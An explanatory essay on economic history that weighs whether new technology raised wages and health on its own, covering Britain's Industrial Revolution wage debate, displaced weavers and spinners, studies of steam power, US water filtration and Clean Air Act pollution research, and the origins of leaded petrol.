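In nearly all these arguments, the answer depends on a number. Automating six tasks lowers wages if output per worker rises by 10 per cent but raises them if it rises by 12 per cent. A rule requiring the filter is worth having if enforcement costs $500,000 a year but not if it costs $700,000. Redistribution is better than steering if it delivers 80 cents on the dollar but not if it delivers 60. Economists who accept the same models can therefore disagree completely about policy because they estimate these numbers differently.

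Researchers can estimate wages and output per worker from historical records, and can compare deaths in places that adopted a law at different times. It's harder to measure how much lobbying distorted a rule, and harder still to value an invention that a rule prevented. Studies are therefore likely to record the benefits of a successful law more fully than its hidden harms. They may also miss benefits that come without policy, such as a gradual fall in prices, because there is no single date around which to compare before and after.

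Economists also can't tell from theory how long a temporary loss will last. If a model predicts that workers gain "in the long run", the recovery could take five years or fifty, and fifty years is a whole working life for someone who starts work at fifteen.

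## What British wage records from the Industrial Revolution show

Britain industrialised first, so economists usually look there first to learn how long workers may wait to benefit from new machines. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared British output per worker with real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

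He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described the poverty of the new industrial cities. Historians usually date the pause from about 1790 to 1840. It is probably the best-known evidence for the institutional view, but historians disagree about its size and cause.

### How historians measure real wages

To build a real-wage series, historians collect the money wages of builders, farm labourers, miners, weavers and others, and average them, giving more weight to occupations with more workers. They then divide the average by a price index, which tracks the cost of a typical working family's shopping.

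The index depends on how much of each product the family buys. Suppose the price of bread rises by 50 per cent and other prices stay the same, while a labourer's pay rises by 15 per cent. If bread takes 30 per cent of the family's budget, the cost of living rises by 15 per cent and the family is no better off. If bread takes 18.5 per cent, the cost of living rises by about 9 per cent and the family appears 5 per cent better off.

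Historians have used both of those percentages. Charles Feinstein, whose wage figures Allen relied on, put bread and flour at about 30 per cent of the budget. In 2005, Gregory Clark put bread at 18.5 per cent, partly because he drew on a political pamphlet from 1734. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that Clark later raised the figure, but that he and Allen still disagree about what bread cost. Clark estimates this from wheat prices because he suspects that bakers lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen uses recorded bread prices because the law fixed the quality of a standard loaf.

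Estimates of real wages depend heavily on the price index used. Feinstein and Clark nearly agree about money wages, but between 1815 and 1851 real wages rise by 21 per cent in Feinstein's series and by 51 per cent in Clark's. Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both price indices and found a rise of 25 per cent.

### A pause that ends without reform

Allen explains the pause with a growth model that contains no unions, voting rights or factory laws. Output depends on capital, land and the amount of work that people can do:

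Y = f(AL, K, T)

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital, T is land, and A measures how much work technology lets each worker do. A rise in A therefore has the same effect on output as adding workers.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each need one machine. A new technique lets each worker do the work of 1.25 people. There is now enough labour for 125 machines, but only 100 exist, so the owners of machines can earn more while wages stay flat. Once investors have built another 25 machines, the shortage ends and wages can rise.

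Allen estimates that Britain was close to this extreme, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.2. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero when every worker needs a fixed amount of capital, as in the example, and one in the Cobb-Douglas model. Much of the capital was housing and other buildings in the growing towns, and a new factory worker needed somewhere to live whatever machine the factory used.

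The money for this capital came from property owners, because household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of rents:

investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × Y

By his figures, profits and rents each took about 22 per cent of national income in 1770, so the equation gives investment of about 7 per cent of income. By 1850 profits took 42 per cent and rents about 10 per cent, which gives investment of nearly 10 per cent. Faster technical progress after 1800 raised profits, and higher profits paid for more investment. By the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as technology required, so the pause ended and wages rose with productivity.

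Population growth also mattered. When Allen ran the model without it, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone can't explain the pause.

The most famous evidence for the institutional view can also be explained without any reform. Allen set his model to match how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the changes in between, as well as the broad pattern up to 1913. This supports the explanation, but the test was easier to pass because estimates of British output existed for only a few of the years before 1860 and Allen filled the gaps with smooth lines. The model also can't be used to test whether bargaining mattered, because Allen assumed that employers always pay workers what one more worker would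 add to output.

Allen argues that wages could not have kept pace with productivity in the early decades because industry needed its owners' savings. But by his own estimate, owners saved only about a fifth of their profits. The pause in wage growth would have been shorter if they had saved more, because capital would have caught up with industry's needs sooner.

### Newer figures for output and pay

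In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020, final version 2022), Nicholas Crafts repeated the comparison with better estimates of output. He kept Feinstein's money wages and Allen's price index, which are among the more pessimistic available. The table sets each series at 100 in 1770 and rounds to whole numbers.

| Year | Output per worker | Real wages, using the prices workers paid | Real wages, using the prices of British output |
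|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

By 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen by only 15.9 per cent and the purchasing power of wages by 11.6 per cent. For 1780 to 1840, the period Allen studied, the new figures show output per worker rising by 38 per cent and real wages by 21 per cent, compared with 46 and 12 per cent in Allen's figures. Wages still grew more slowly than output, but the gap is much smaller than Allen found.

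On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because there was little economic growth to share. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers even in 1851. Early steam engines burned so much coal that few firms found them worth buying, and before 1830 steam added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to what happens when a technology raises productivity quickly.

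Crafts also offers a counterfactual that favours technology. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the economy had earlier been able to support without wages falling. Crafts calculates from the earlier relationship between population and pay that the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent, but wages rose by nearly 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that the old relationship would have continued, but it suggests that technology can bring a large benefit even when wages are flat.

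### Whose prices?

The table has two columns for wages because workers didn't buy the same things that Britain produced. Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings a yard, or 20 shillings in all. The employer pays 12 shillings of that in wages, or 60 per cent. Better machines later let the worker make 15 yards a week, but the price falls to 1.6 shillings a yard, so the cloth sells for 24 shillings. The employer still pays 60 per cent in wages, which is now 14.4 shillings.

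Measured in cloth, the wage has risen by 50 per cent, from 6 yards to 9, as much as output has. But the worker mostly buys food, so if the cost of living has risen by 10 per cent, the new wage buys only about 9 per cent more than the old one. The employer's share has not grown. Much of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of whom lived abroad. Cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by 1814–16, and between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 per cent relative to that of its imports.

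The labour share compares wages with the value of what workers produce, so output prices are the right ones for calculating it. Using them, Crafts found that the share fell from 61 per cent in 1770 to 56 per cent in 1800, then recovered to 60 per cent by 1860. In Allen's figures, it fell from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860. Crafts agrees that the profit share rose, from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but finds that this came at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent.

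The right way to judge whether workers' lives improved is to adjust their wages for the prices they paid. By that measure, real wages rose by 14 per cent in the sixty years to 1830, which is very little for a working lifetime.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses output prices to argue that employers paid fairly and that war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive. It concludes that the "villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines". But the table limits how much food prices can explain, because wages in 1840 were only 10 per cent higher when measured in output prices than in workers' prices. And if tariffs did hurt workers, then the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which imposed them, was a reform that helped. So although it counts against government that bad policy explains part of the pause, this doesn't support leaving things alone.

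The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, defends technology in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025). It argues well that because productivity grew slowly, owners could not have taken gains that did not yet exist. It also says that many historians reject the idea of a fifty-year wait for higher wages, but whether workers waited that long depends heavily on which wage series one believes.

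### The optimists' estimates

Real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840 in Clark's series, and by 35 per cent in a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. If output per worker rose by 38 per cent, wages grew faster than output per worker by Clark's figures and roughly as fast by Humphries and Weisdorf's.

Allen rejects Clark's conclusion mainly because of the price of bread and Clark's claim that output grew slowly, which requires Britain to have been richer in 1801 than other historians believe. Clark based part of that claim on the rents charities charged for new lettings. Rents were rising quickly during the Napoleonic Wars, so new tenants paid more than existing ones, and the figures overstate the average rent. Allen also reran his model with Clark's wages and still found a pause, though a milder one.

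Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic wage series. Allen's case on bread also seems strong, because he uses recorded prices, while Clark relies on an inference about quality. Even so, serious estimates of real wage growth over those sixty years range from 12 to 46.5 per cent. The highest estimate amounts to about 0.6 per cent a year, so all the series show slow growth by modern standards, but they differ on whether workers fell behind.

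Annual earnings can also rise because people work more. Some historians think the British working year lengthened in this period, and Allen did not adjust his figures for it. Wages also don't measure health, so a family in a crowded industrial town could have earned more than its grandparents and still lived worse. Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831, and in one part of Manchester 33 privies served 7,095 people.

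### What wages can say about causes

All the pessimistic series show faster wage growth from some time in the 1830s or 1840s. Telephones and commercial typewriters arrived in the 1870s, about thirty years too late to have started the rise. This counts against one of the two causes given in a popular account of the pause (Fortune, 2026), which credits new industries "like typing and manning phones" and a shift in political institutions.

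Acemoglu and Johnson credit the rise in wages to technologies that gave people new tasks, above all the railways, along with wider voting rights and trade unions. The railways fit the dates well, since the first major line opened in 1830, but the political changes fit less well. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and that year's reform mainly helped the middle class. Many urban working men gained the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871, so these changes can't have started the rise in wages. They may have strengthened it, because between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year in Allen's figures while output per worker grew by 1.03 per cent.

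They may also have played no part in the rise in pay. Cheap American grain arrived in the same decades, and many Britons emigrated, which made workers scarcer at home. A wage series can show when pay rose and by how much, but it can't separate the effects of changes that happened in the same country at the same time.

### The handloom weavers

Some workers also suffered heavy losses that don't show up in averages. In the cotton industry, machines first helped weavers and then ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that cheap factory yarn greatly increased the demand for hand weavers and sharply raised their earnings. Thousands took up weaving because it was easy to learn and they could do it at home.

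Acemoglu and Johnson report that by 1806, 184,000 handloom weavers were earning an average of 240 old pence (£1) a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. Their average pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. A parliamentary committee worked out how much food a weaver's earnings could buy, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds of food a week around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

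Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures suggest that the power loom, which they blame for the fall in weavers' pay, was not the main cause at first. In 1820, after most of the fall, factories employed only 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 people still wove by hand. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Overcrowding in the trade is a more likely cause of the early fall, as the number of handloom weavers had grown by 30 per cent since 1806. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1850 only about 40,000 handloom weavers were left.

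The size of the weavers' loss depends on the starting year. Crafts cites figures that put their weekly pay at 75 pence in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again in 1830. Mechanised spinning had created most of the good pay that later disappeared. The fall was still harsh for someone who learned the trade in 1805, particularly as prices were much higher in 1830 than in 1770.

Some weavers stayed in the trade because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline. But until the 1820s there were few factory jobs to move to, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. The law barred workers from bargaining together, while factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire people who had left another mill. The right to bargain might have improved factory pay, but no union could have kept up the price of hand-woven cloth once machines made cloth so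 much more cheaply. Weavers needed relief or another trade, and Parliament largely ignored their petitions.

The weavers probably also changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the ...". Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main book, saying that his opinion had changed considerably. He also wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labor.

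Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded Ricardo, though no document confirms this. He had read a similar argument by the writer John Barton in 1817 and rejected it, but from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he heard how little many workers earned. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues think that Ricardo, in the new chapter, still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour. If so, his view was close to Allen's model, in which wages rise only after a long delay.

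### The hand-spinners

Hand spinners, a larger group, lost their work earlier and drew less attention from economists. Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (2026) that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women and children. In the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor quotes his figure that spinning employed nearly one in six women and children.

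Most spinners fitted the work around farm labour and housework, so it brought in money in months when farms weren't hiring. Spinning machines then raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. The factories that used them employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. One was an 1834 national survey by the Poor Law Commission, an official inquiry into poor relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14 per cent said there was no work for women. Another 34 per cent reported little or irregular work and 19 per cent reported seasonal work, with some parishes counted in both of those groups. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

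He also compared the replies with the notes of Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured England around 1770. In the places that appear in both sources, women could find work everywhere in 1770. More than 40 per cent of these places reported spinning in 1770, but none did by 1834. Half had little or irregular work for women by then, and more than 20 per cent had only seasonal work.

This is strong evidence that hand-spinning disappeared and that many women found nothing as good to replace it. It's weaker evidence about how much of the shortage of work the machines caused, because population growth and changes in farming also affected women's work in the sixty years between the two dates compared. Young and the parish officials were also answering different questions for different purposes. Schneider acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how many spinners became unemployed.

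His findings still contradict The Economist's claim that technology has never put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. They also show that the wage records miss people who lost their work. A woman who earned a few pence a week from spinning in 1770 and nothing in 1830 is no longer counted in the average wage of people in work, so her loss does not lower it.

Other people found better jobs. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. This is the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, but few of the new jobs can have gone to middle-aged women in villages that had lost their spinning work.

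### The same machines in other places

Noah Smith's example of the garment industry in China and Bangladesh, from his Noahpinion review, suggests that machines did not hold wages down there. They should have if the machines themselves held wages down in Britain.

The comparison is inexact. For Bangladesh, Smith reports a rise in incomes across the whole country, not in garment workers' pay. Sewing clothes also still takes a person at each machine, so a factory that wins more orders has to hire more people. In this respect, garment work is more like British handloom weaving in the boom years than power-loom weaving. A new factory in Bangladesh also mostly takes work from people in other countries, while the power loom took work from people living near the factory. But garment workers' pay rose quickly in China, which does not allow independent unions, and this is evidence against the claim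 that wages rise only where workers have power.

*The Effect of Mechanisation on Labour* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2023) tests the effect of steam power more closely by comparing French local industries that installed steam engines with those that didn't. It follows 2,614 of these industries, such as flour milling in a particular district, through industrial censuses from the 1840s and 1860s. The data are French because Britain has no comparable records until after 1900.

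A simple comparison could mislead, because industries that were already thriving may have been better able to afford engines. So the researchers used geography. Coal was expensive to transport, and knowledge of steam engines spread from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where France's first commercial engine had pumped water from a mine. Industries close to coal or to Fresnes were therefore more likely to adopt steam, for reasons largely unrelated to how well they were already doing.

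By this method's estimates, employment grew 122 per cent more in industries that adopted steam between the two censuses than in those without it. Men's wages grew 20 per cent more, women's 31 per cent more and children's 24 per cent more. The labour share and the proportion of women and children in the workforce did not change significantly. Industries that had already adopted steam before the 1840s showed similar gains, so the benefit was not short-lived.

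One ironmaster's letters show how this could happen. In 1835 a Mr Bouchot, whose foundry near Besançon ran on water power, asked permission to take more water from the river Doubs. The river's chief engineer refused because this would have stopped boats from passing. Bouchot bought two steam engines instead, and hired eight more blacksmiths, a foreman and a mechanic to expand production.

His engines replaced water power from a river, not the work of the blacksmiths. This is probably why steam raised wages when the power loom did not, so the French results can't rule out that the power loom held wages down. The results also come from comparing industries with each other. If growing steam-powered mills took customers from mills without steam, part of the measured benefit was a loss to workers elsewhere. Coal may have raised local wages in other ways, for example by attracting railways, although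 Ridolfi and colleagues accounted for each district's distance from a railway. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that mechanisation in general held wages down, and they come from a period when French workers had little legal power to bargain.

*From Steam Power to Artificial Intelligence* (Becker, Dustmann and Ku, 2025) finds that the benefits can last much longer. It compares German regions by the number of steam engines they had in 1875. Between 1975 and 2019, average wages in the top tenth of regions were 4.59 per cent higher than in regions with an average number of engines. The top regions also had more graduates and more patents, and their more productive firms accounted for nearly half of the wage difference. The study can't show how workers fared when the engines first arrived, or what German wages would have been without public schools, unions or social insurance,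 since regions with many engines and those with few all had these institutions.

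## Natural experiments on clean water, air pollution and car safety

Philadelphia began filtering its drinking water before 1910, but Chicago waited until 1947. Engineers in both cities knew how to build the same sand filters, so the gap came from the cities' decisions rather than technical limits. Cases like this let researchers estimate how much people gain when a government acts on a problem that technology can already solve. Researchers can't get this estimate from national wage records, because too many things that affect wages change at once.

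### Whether markets would have cleaned the cities

The economist Richard Easterlin (1999), in *How Beneficent is the Market?*, argues that markets did little to reduce deaths from infectious disease. Life expectancy started to rise quickly around 1871 in England and Wales and around 1875 in Sweden, although rapid economic growth had begun about 75 years apart in the two countries. In Japan the rise began around 1923, and in India around 1945. Easterlin thinks these dates fit the spread of new knowledge about disease better than the spread of wealth. He admits that the dating is somewhat arbitrary, and he covers only six countries.

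His account of how markets dealt with filth is more persuasive. Around 1840 a dealer in the Scottish port of Greenock kept about 100 cubic yards of filth beside a street where fever was common, and sold it by the cartload as manure. Old filth fetched a higher price than new, so he never cleared the heap. He and his customers gained, but the neighbours had to cover their food to keep the flies off. Private companies sold piped water mostly to richer households. Working-class families in Burton-on-Trent bought an average of nine buckets a week for five or more people. Even the rich couldn't reliably buy safe water, because water that looks clear can carry typhoid.

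Easterlin concludes that governments were the "pivotal player". They built sewers and waterworks, and they also ran the campaigns that taught households about hygiene.

The best-known rival explanation is Thomas McKeown's. In *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976), McKeown, a professor of social medicine, argued that better nutrition was the main cause of the fall in deaths in England and Wales from the mid-nineteenth century, because medical advances came too late to explain it. If he was right, economic growth lengthened lives largely by itself. But he inferred the role of nutrition by ruling out other causes, and he admitted that he had no direct evidence of what individuals ate. Easterlin cites a study of British soldiers stationed at home, whose death rate fell rapidly in the middle of that century although their diet hardly changed.

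In *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850-1914*, the historian Simon Szreter re-examined McKeown's evidence and credited much of the decline in mortality to local public health work. He pointed out that deaths from bronchitis and pneumonia rose for much of the period, though better-fed people should have been more resistant to these diseases.

Historians still disagree about how much public investment in sanitation reduced deaths in Britain. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, describe recent studies that reach opposite conclusions from much the same British records. One attributes up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900 to public investment, while others find no clear link, partly because deaths fell in the countryside too. Aidt and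 colleagues measured spending on pipes and sewers in the 16 largest English cities outside London. They found that sewers alone could account for about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths between 1880 and 1909, and that sewers saved more lives where the city had also invested in water.

Clean water might prevent fewer deaths than one would expect. Typhoid and cholera spread mainly through water, but many of the milder infections that killed babies spread more through food, flies and unwashed hands. Filtering water does not block those routes.

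### Filters in American cities

By 1900 many American cities had made their drinking water dangerous by building sewers that emptied into the rivers and lakes they drew it from. Sewage from cities upstream also contaminated the water of cities downstream. Starting in 1887, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran experiments in Lawrence, Massachusetts, showing that sand filters made water cleaner. In 1908 Jersey City began adding chlorine to its water supply, which was even cheaper than filtering.

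City councils had to pay for the filters, and they often took years to agree. *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller, 2004) describes the delays in Philadelphia. The council authorised an experimental filter plant in 1892, during a cholera scare in Europe, and dropped it when the scare passed. A private consortium then offered to supply filtered water for fifty years. Its plan nearly passed before a junior councillor revealed in 1898 that he and others had been offered bribes to support it. A council committee that critics called "the typhoid thirteen" blocked the next proposal. Construction had to wait for a new mayor in 1900, and most of the city got filtered water only late in that decade.

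This is a good example of government failure, but it also helps researchers. If bribery and elections decided when a city got its filters, then the date had little to do with how fast deaths were already falling there. David Cutler and Grant Miller used this to compare 13 cities from 1900 to 1936. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(death rate) = β₁ × filter + β₂ × chlorine + β₃ × (filter × chlorine) + city + year + other factors

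"Filter" is 1 in years when most of a city's people drank filtered water and 0 before, and "chlorine" is defined the same way for chlorinated water. The city and year terms serve the same purpose as the subtraction in the earlier two-town example, so β₁ measures how much more deaths fell in cities that got filters than in cities without them.

Cutler and Miller estimated that filtration cut typhoid deaths by 46 per cent, infant deaths by 43 per cent and all deaths by 16 per cent. Filtration and chlorination together cut total deaths by 13 per cent. Deaths had fallen by about 30 per cent over the period, so clean water seemed to explain 43 per cent of the fall (13 ÷ 30), and 74 per cent of the fall among infants. Neither technology affected deaths from cancer and diabetes, which dirty water doesn't cause. Cutler and Miller put the cost at about $500 for each year of life saved, in 2003 dollars.

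### Why a second study found much less

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2018), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, repeated the analysis with 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They agreed that filters cut typhoid deaths sharply, by nearly 40 per cent. But they found that filters reduced infant deaths by only 11 to 13 per cent and total deaths by only 1 to 3 per cent, with the effect on total deaths too small to distinguish from zero.

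The estimates for infants differ because Cutler and Miller copied 79 of their 410 counts of infant deaths incorrectly from the official volumes. Correcting the errors shrinks the estimated effect of filtration from a fall of about 35 per cent (43 log points) to one of 12 per cent (13 log points).

The dispute over total deaths is harder to resolve because it depends on how many people lived in each city between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used official death rates based on population estimates made before the 1920 census. For later years, they estimated population from the censuses. Detroit's official rate for 1917 was based on a population of slightly more than 600,000, but the censuses imply more than 800,000. The lower figure produced a rate of 1,894 deaths per 100,000 people instead of 1,405. The change in method alone made Detroit's death rate appear to fall sharply.

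In their rejoinder, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) start from Cutler and Miller's revised estimate and change one thing at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the analysis | Effect of filtration on total deaths (log points) |
|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller's revised estimate | −14 |
| Use a more standard statistical model | −10 |
| Allow for other public health measures | −8.3 |
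| Use census-based population throughout | −7.8 |
| Correct starting dates, then add years and cities | −2.3 to −4.2 |

The order of the steps matters. In Cutler and Miller's own model, changing the population figures alone cuts the effect from 14 to 6. An estimate that moves this much under reasonable changes is a weak basis for any precise claim.

Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, acknowledge the copying errors and a smaller effect on infants, but still credit filtration with 38 per cent of the fall in total deaths. They say that most of the remaining disagreement comes from the population figures and from how to treat years when a city was only partly supplied, and that ideal population data are hard to find. Anderson and colleagues' lowest estimates imply a share of only 8 to 14 per cent. Anderson and colleagues have the better case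 on Detroit, where the official population guess was plainly wrong, so the 38 per cent figure is probably too high.

The effect on typhoid remains, as does a reduction in infant deaths of about an eighth. In a later study, NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, Anderson, Charles and Rees report that chlorination reduced deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent but had no measurable effect on white infants, a difference that averages had hidden. They suggest that Black families were less able to boil or disinfect their water, or that their children were more often malnourished and so more vulnerable.

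Nobody has shown what caused the rest of the decline. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Anderson, Charles and Rees point to better nutrition and living conditions, but call this "an educated guess". Infant deaths from summer diarrhoea fell steeply before 1930, and filters had little effect on them, so better refrigeration may have helped. That would support the view that technology improves lives by itself. But the American death rate had also fallen from about 22 per 1,000 people in the 1850s to 18 in 1900, before the period either study covers. Some of that earlier fall may have come from the sewers and aqueducts that cities built in the nineteenth century, whose effects these studies can't measure.

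### Why American factories pollute less

In October 1948, smog from metal works killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, within a few days. Factories could already burn cleaner fuel or catch some of their smoke, but they had little reason to pay for it because the harm fell on other people. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963. It greatly strengthened the law in 1970, when it required national limits on common pollutants, and did so again in 1990.

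Between 1990 and 2008, American manufacturers' emissions of these pollutants fell by 60 per cent while their output grew substantially. In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), the economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker asked whether regulation, better technology or foreign trade caused the decline.

They began by splitting the change into three parts. Total pollution Z is the sum, over all products, of how much factories make and how much they pollute in making it:

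Z = X × Σ κₛeₛ

X is total output, κₛ is product s's share of it, and eₛ is the pollution per dollar of product s. Pollution can therefore fall because factories make less (scale), switch to cleaner products (product mix), or make the same products more cleanly (technique).

Suppose a country makes 50 units of steel, each causing 10 kilograms of pollution, and 50 units of furniture, each causing 2. Total pollution is 600 kilograms. If output of both grows by 20 per cent, pollution rises to 720. If total output grows by the same amount but steel shrinks to 40 units and furniture grows to 80, pollution falls to 560, although no factory has become cleaner. If both industries grow by 20 per cent and halve their pollution per unit, it falls to 360.

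Shapiro and Walker studied 1,440 products, using census records of what each factory made and the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of what it emitted. They calculated what emissions would have been in 2008 if each product's pollution rate had stayed at its 1990 level. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, would have risen by 20 to 30 per cent, but they fell by almost half. The product mix had hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from cleaner production of the same goods. At least for manufacturing, this rules out the popular idea that America cleaned its air mainly by sending its dirty industries to China.

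### How a model gives the credit to regulation

The split can't show why production became cleaner. Regulation could have forced it, but more productive factories also pollute less for each unit they make, so ordinary technical progress might have done it too. To separate these causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model of firms that choose how much to spend on cutting pollution. The model treats pollution as something a firm uses up in production, like labour:

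q = z^α × (φl)^(1−α)

Here q is output, z is pollution, l is labour and φ is the firm's productivity. A firm can pollute less by moving workers from production to cleaning up, and α is the share of its costs that would go on pollution taxes if it had to pay them. Shapiro and Walker estimated α from counties that had newly broken federal air standards, where the law makes polluters install controls. Their estimate of 0.011 means that firms behaved as if pollution taxes took about 1 per cent of their costs.

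The United States has no such tax. It has hundreds of overlapping rules, including 46 local air rules for manufacturers in the Los Angeles area alone by one count. The model converts them all into the single tax that would have made firms behave as they did. The change in that tax is:

change in tax = (change in firms entering × change in wages) ÷ change in emissions

If emissions halve while wages and the number of firms entering stay the same, the implied tax doubles. The implied tax on nitrogen oxides roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, and the tax on the other regulated pollutants rose by at least as much.

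Shapiro and Walker then let one cause at a time change as it actually had and held the others at their 1990 levels. Foreign competition alone would have lowered nitrogen oxide emissions by about 5 per cent by 2008. Changes in American productivity and export costs would have left emissions almost unchanged. Changes in what people bought would have raised them by around 20 per cent after 2000. Tighter regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall.

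Productivity did so little to reduce pollution because the resources it saves go into other production that also pollutes. For example, a steelworks that needs fewer workers and less fuel to make each tonne of steel pollutes less per tonne, but the workers and fuel it no longer needs go to other factories.

The model depends on strong assumptions. It divides the world into the United States and everywhere else, has one kind of input and groups products into 17 industries. Shapiro and Walker also assume that productivity growth saves all inputs equally and that regulation never makes a firm more inventive. The most serious weakness is that they infer regulation from emissions instead of measuring it directly, so anything outside the model that made factories cleaner would be counted as stricter regulation.

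They checked this in two ways. From 2003 a scheme in the eastern states required power stations and some large factories to hold permits for their nitrogen oxide emissions. The implied tax in the affected industries rose by about 230 per cent compared with similar industries elsewhere, and it had not been rising faster before the scheme began. They also applied the method to carbon dioxide, which almost no American law restricted at the time. Its implied tax fell by about 4 per cent, while those on the regulated pollutants rose by 100 to 250 per cent. If factories had become cleaner just by burning less fuel, carbon dioxide emissions should have fallen too, but they changed little.

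The carbon dioxide result is the strongest evidence in the study, because the same factories in the same years cut the gases that the law restricted but not carbon dioxide, which it didn't restrict. Cheaper scrubbers could also produce this pattern, since they remove other pollutants from smoke but leave the carbon dioxide. If scrubbers did become cheaper, the model's estimate of how much stricter the rules became would be too high. But few factories would have bought a scrubber without a rule, just as the factory in the earlier example wouldn't fit a filter.

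### What cleaner air did for health

Microeconomic Insights' plain-language account of the study, *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, cites an official estimate that cleaner American air since 1990 prevents several hundred thousand early deaths a year. The estimate covers all sources of pollution, not only factories, and the agency that produced it also writes the pollution rules.

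Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone offered more direct evidence in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (2003). The 1970 law put strict controls on polluters in counties where soot and dust exceeded a federal limit. Counties just above the limit were much like those just below it, except for the controls. Between 1971 and 1972, soot and dust fell more in the counties above the limit, and so did infant deaths. Chay and Greenstone estimated that a 1 per cent fall in soot and dust reduced infant deaths by 0.5 per cent, and that about 1,300 more infants would have died in 1972 without the law.

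Soot was already declining in many cities before 1970, as Indur Goklany stresses in *Clearing the Air* (1999). Households were replacing coal with gas and oil, and some cities had their own smoke laws. This weakens any claim that federal law caused the whole improvement since the 1940s. It weakens Chay and Greenstone's result much less, because counties both above and below the limit were changing their fuel.

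### Lead in petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol also worked, but drivers would have needed far more of it and no company could patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol.

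At a government conference in 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee of experts then tested a few hundred men, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades, and Robert Kehoe, who also advised the main manufacturer, led much of it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural.

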